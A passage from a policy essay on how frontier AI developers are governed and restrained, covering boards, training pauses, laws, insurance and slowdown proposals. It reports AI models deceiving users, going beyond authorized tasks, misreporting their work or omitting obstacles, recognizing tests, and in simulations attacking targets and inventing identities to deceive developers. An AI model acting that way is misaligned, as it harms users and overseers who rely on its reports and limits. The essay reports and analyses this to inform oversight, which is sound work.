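Anthropic gave a similar role to people with no financial stake in the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, has up to five trustees, who choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of share that mainly lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Its appointees, who have included Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, became a majority of the board in April 2026.

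Anthropic's trustees are more independent than OpenAI's committee but have less direct power. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release, and told the board and the trust. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder with a large stake in the company. Trustees who disagreed could replace directors, who could then overrule or replace the chief executive. That might work over several months but might be too slow to stop a launch that is days away. The trust has appointed directors, but nobody has reported that it tried to stop a release. Anthropic's board consults the trust before changing the framework, so the trustees presumably knew in advance that the company would drop its pause commitment in February 2026.

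Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its listing in November lowered the stake that shareholders need to enforce that status in court. Under Delaware law, shareholders who think the directors have failed to balance profit and public benefit can sue only if together they own 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2 per cent is $30 billion, while $2 million is about 24,000 shares at the offer price. But shareholders might equally sue because the directors had sacrificed too much profit, and the law protects nearly any decision that informed, disinterested directors could reasonably defend. Members of the public harmed by a model cannot sue under this law.

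The listing may matter more for the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Until November, those shareholders were founders, employees and investors who had chosen Anthropic knowing about the trust. They now include funds that buy whatever is in an index. The strategic partners' shares carry no votes, which limits the partners' influence. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes a less formal pressure: a company with a very high valuation has to keep offering better models to justify it. OpenAI would face both kinds of pressure after its own listing, although the Foundation could keep its right to appoint directors.

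### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers are controlled like ordinary companies. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Its chief executive answers to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk's xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024, and in February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, which Musk also controls.

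| Body | Power over a release | Who appoints and removes it | Financial interest | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Can halt it | The Foundation's board | The Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI | No known halt |
| Anthropic's trust | Only through the directors it elects | The trustees choose their successors | None | Has appointed directors; no known halt |
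| Google DeepMind's leaders | Can halt it unless Alphabet overrules them | Alphabet | Alphabet shares | No independent check to use |
| Meta's chief executive | Can halt it | Effectively himself | A very large holding | No independent check to use |
| xAI's owner | Can halt it | Effectively himself | A very large holding | No independent check to use |

Founder control has one advantage in a boom, in that it leaves leaders free to be cautious. Investors cannot dismiss Zuckerberg for delaying a model, and Google's leaders could rely on profits from its other businesses if they delayed one. But nobody inside either company could force its leaders to be cautious.

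### Orders from the White House

According to DW, the White House ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend use of its Fable and Mythos models on national security grounds, and later eased the restrictions. Officials feared that foreign armed forces or spies would use the models to find weaknesses in software. OpenAI agreed to a White House request to delay GPT-5.6 for similar reasons, but said such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them.

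These interventions had two qualities that the internal bodies lack, since the White House had no financial stake in the launch and the companies complied. But no published standard set out what would trigger an order or end it, and the officials were worried about foreign powers, not about the developers' own controls. In September, after OpenAI's agents had misbehaved on government websites, President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes", as Condon reported, which leaves officials' power to stop a model of little use.

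### The pauses of August 2026

OpenAI imposed the next restraint itself. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had committed in the framework to pausing development at that level.

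OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that did not yet meet new security rules. The pause was partial, since some training and testing of Astra continued under the strictest rules. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, quotes Mia Glaese, who led safety at OpenAI, as saying it was "very far from everything running back to normal".

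OpenAI said the work had brought great cost and delay but gave only one figure. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. If a group of agents needs 1,000 chips, monitoring them takes about 200 more. The 20 per cent that OpenAI once promised its Superalignment team was a share of the company's total computing power. Because the new monitoring grows with the number of agents, it should not fall behind as Anthropic's reviewers did. However, cutting it would bring a large and permanent saving, which may tempt managers once the memory of the summer fades.

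The restraint was real but short. By 4 September, four weeks after the "Critical" finding, GPT-6 Astra was on sale.

Anthropic seemed at first to take the opposite position. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the company later disclosed a pause of several weeks in training its unreleased models, after two incidents that came to light in late July. The two statements are compatible, since Anthropic's policy lets it pause when it does not have to. But customers and investors learned of the pause only afterwards, so nobody outside the company could have objected if it had been too short.

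### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave up more in September, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. People had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal broke the news.

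*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the shelved model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it also did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the task its user had authorized and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Doing worse on both is particularly bad in a model meant to work alone, because a user who is not watching can rely only on the model's report.

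The timing was bad for OpenAI. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the company's annual developer conference was the next day and that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI was also looking for new investors. Jackson addresses the suspicion that it was advertising how powerful its models are, and replies that investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems. I find no reason in the public record to prefer the cynical reading.

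Jain explained the decision in public, and nobody has reported that the Foundation's committee or a government ordered it. It was apparently an ordinary management decision based on the safety team's tests.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, between five and nine weeks after the cancellation, so customers waited roughly a month longer than planned for an improved model. OpenAI had said it would keep using the same base model, so it lost only part of its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most alignment tests. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. This looks like a milder form of one of the faults that led to GPT-6.1's cancellation. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*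 (November 2026), Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes its good scores harder to trust.

OpenAI seems to have judged both models largely by comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which is a weak standard if that model was unsafe. On the day of the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had invented identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to suspect it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it described as real. Requiring each model to be no worse than the last can stop a decline, but it does not require a company to withdraw a model it already sells, and OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra.

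### Why the developers held back

Legal structures explain little of the restraint at OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies have quite different structures, yet both paused training in the same summer. Nonprofit control also did not prevent OpenAI from squeezing its tests of GPT-4o into a week in May 2024.

Altman also ran OpenAI both times, so his character cannot explain the change, although he may have changed his mind. In September he said that safety, not business pressure, had to set the company's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). A company that depends on its leader's current views has no protection if they change again.

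The biggest change since 2024 was in the danger and the publicity it attracted. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems and OpenAI's own, Anthropic had found break-ins of its own, and lawmakers were demanding action. Fear of reputational damage and new laws would explain why both companies acted within weeks of these events. If fear was the reason, restraint should weaken after a long quiet period, much as lending standards do. The pauses so far cannot test this, because there has been no quiet period since.

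The slowdown of Astra in August is the best evidence for a written rule. OpenAI had committed to slowing down well before it knew which model would trigger the commitment, and it told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. It did not use the exception it allows itself when rivals are careless, which Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. But OpenAI decided for itself when the threshold had been reached and when the safeguards were good enough.

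Astra's hacking ability tested OpenAI's discipline more than the faults of GPT-6.1 did. A model that lies about its work and ignores its instructions is a bad product, and OpenAI might have withheld it just to avoid annoying customers. Many customers would pay for skill at finding software flaws, while much of the harm from misuse would fall on other people. Safety discipline requires a developer to give up something valuable for the benefit of others, as OpenAI briefly did by slowing Astra.

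Employees may have mattered as much as any formal body. In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the American government to back tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had overturned a board decision by threatening to leave. Employees could use the same threat to protect a cautious decision, as long as they think caution is worth the loss in the value of their shares.

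### State and European laws

Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision about GPT-6.1 but that no private company should make such decisions. Existing laws mostly leave them to the developers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, equal to about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter pace. The law does not let the state block a release, and a developer may loosen its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification.

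Companies can also become careful about what they promise when the law can enforce it. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with the Californian and European rules. This document is separate from the older framework that made OpenAI slow down Astra. OpenAI says the older framework covers practices that go beyond the law and may define catastrophic risk differently. California may therefore have been unable to enforce the commitment that mattered most in August.

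California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026). A lawsuit can cost far more than a fine under SB 53, but it comes after the damage, and a court has yet to rule on this one. California can also constrain OpenAI through the conditions of the 2025 restructuring, which apply before a release.

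New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. It also creates an office to oversee developers within the state's financial regulator, which penalized Coinbase for its backlog of alerts. An earlier version of the bill would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits this ban and has no other provision that could stop a launch.

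The European Union's AI Act is stronger. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, which for OpenAI would be about $1.2 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But it does not have to approve models in advance, and its powers are so new that it is unclear how it will use them against a company whose products are in high demand.

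### Compulsory insurance

Lawsuits deter a company only up to the value of its assets. Insurance could extend the deterrent, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to prevent them. But insurance could also make the company less careful, because someone else would pay for its accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the first effect outweighs the second.

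Suppose a law requires a developer to carry $50 billion of insurance, and a shortcut would raise the chance of an accident that large from 1 to 3 per cent a year. If the insurer notices, the fair premium rises from $500 million to $1.5 billion a year, so the shortcut costs the developer $1 billion a year even if nothing goes wrong. If the insurer does not notice, the premium stays the same and the insurer bears the $50 billion of possible losses, so the shortcut is more attractive than it would be without insurance.

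Trout finds that insurers are most useful for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers already punish companies for ordinary product faults. A law requiring broad but shallow cover would therefore achieve little. Trout prefers a narrow requirement for catastrophic risks, with a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it insures. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want to know how they ran their tests. That would partly correct the problem described in Bouvard and Lee's model, where no firm considers how its haste affects the others. Trout would also forbid a developer to insure itself through a company it alone owns.

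Insurers competing for business, like banks competing to lend, sometimes charge too little, and a long run without claims would make low premiums look justified. A single insurer also avoids this danger, but it would still have to price disasters that have never happened, and if it were a mutual, its owners would all want low premiums. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. No law yet requires frontier developers to carry such insurance.

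### Evaluators inside the companies

An insurer or a regulator needs to know what happens inside an AI developer. The embedded evaluators that Apollo Research proposed could find out without relying on what managers choose to show them.

With access alone, evaluators could report a danger but not make anyone act, like UBS's internal auditors. Mills also describes doubts about the independence of evaluators, because some have close ties to the industry and share investors and funders with it. An evaluator who needs a developer's permission to enter the building, or hopes to work there later, has a conflict of interest like that of the risk manager who wants a job on the trading desk. Public funding and a legal right of entry would resolve much of this conflict.

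OpenAI has accepted part of the argument. On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of the kind OpenAI had paused. This requirement would have little force unless someone outside the company had the power to reject those documents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, supports stronger public institutions to test models before release but puts off detailed proposals for slowing development.

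### Proposals to slow development

A rule that slows only one developer helps its rivals, so most serious proposals now try to slow all of them. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

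The wait would be a serious constraint. If a developer produced a much stronger model every six months, it could not use its newest model for a third to a half of the time. It could continue other research meanwhile, and the safety staff would get the weeks they lacked in 2024.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies were seeking rules to protect themselves from competitors. The charge is reasonable in principle. Anthropic can pay for risk assessments and outside tests much more easily than a new company can, and it made its proposal in the month its shares began trading. By Hellmann and colleagues' argument, protecting a company's profits can also make it more careful, though weaker competition can still hurt its customers.

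But Sacks's objection applies to some parts of the plan more than others. A waiting period would set back the leading developer most, because it has the strongest models to use. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would not affect small companies. The objection would be stronger if the law required every developer to pay for the same tests, or let the largest companies write the standards. OpenAI has in fact proposed that frontier developers start on their own voluntary standards, with or without the government.

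Developers could also agree to stop when tests reveal a certain danger, which Felstead lists among the useful forms of cooperation. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI has never acted on that promise, which would be hard to reconcile with a stock market listing. American competition law is an obstacle to agreements between companies, which would also need a way to detect cheating. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that slowing down had to be predictable and verifiable across the industry, and that ad hoc decisions by each company were only a first step.

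The table judges each outside constraint by the features that mattered in banks and crypto firms.

| Constraint | Independent of developers | Power to stop | Pay separate from launches | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's and New York's laws | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but with small fines |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes | Yes, with large fines |
| White House intervention | Yes, but it follows the president's priorities | Yes, used in June 2026 | Yes | An order to Anthropic, a request to OpenAI |
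| Compulsory insurance from a mutual | Partly, since developers would own it | Only by refusing cover | Partly | None yet |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly | No | Depends on who funds them | None yet |
| Amodei's proposed law | Yes, if the government appoints the evaluators | Yes | Yes, if public money pays them | None yet |

Trump would have to sign an American law, and he says that people who want to slow AI "want to stop our progress". In the same week, though, he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. If that led to a way to check what each side was training, it would weaken the most common argument against slowing down, which is that China would not slow down too.
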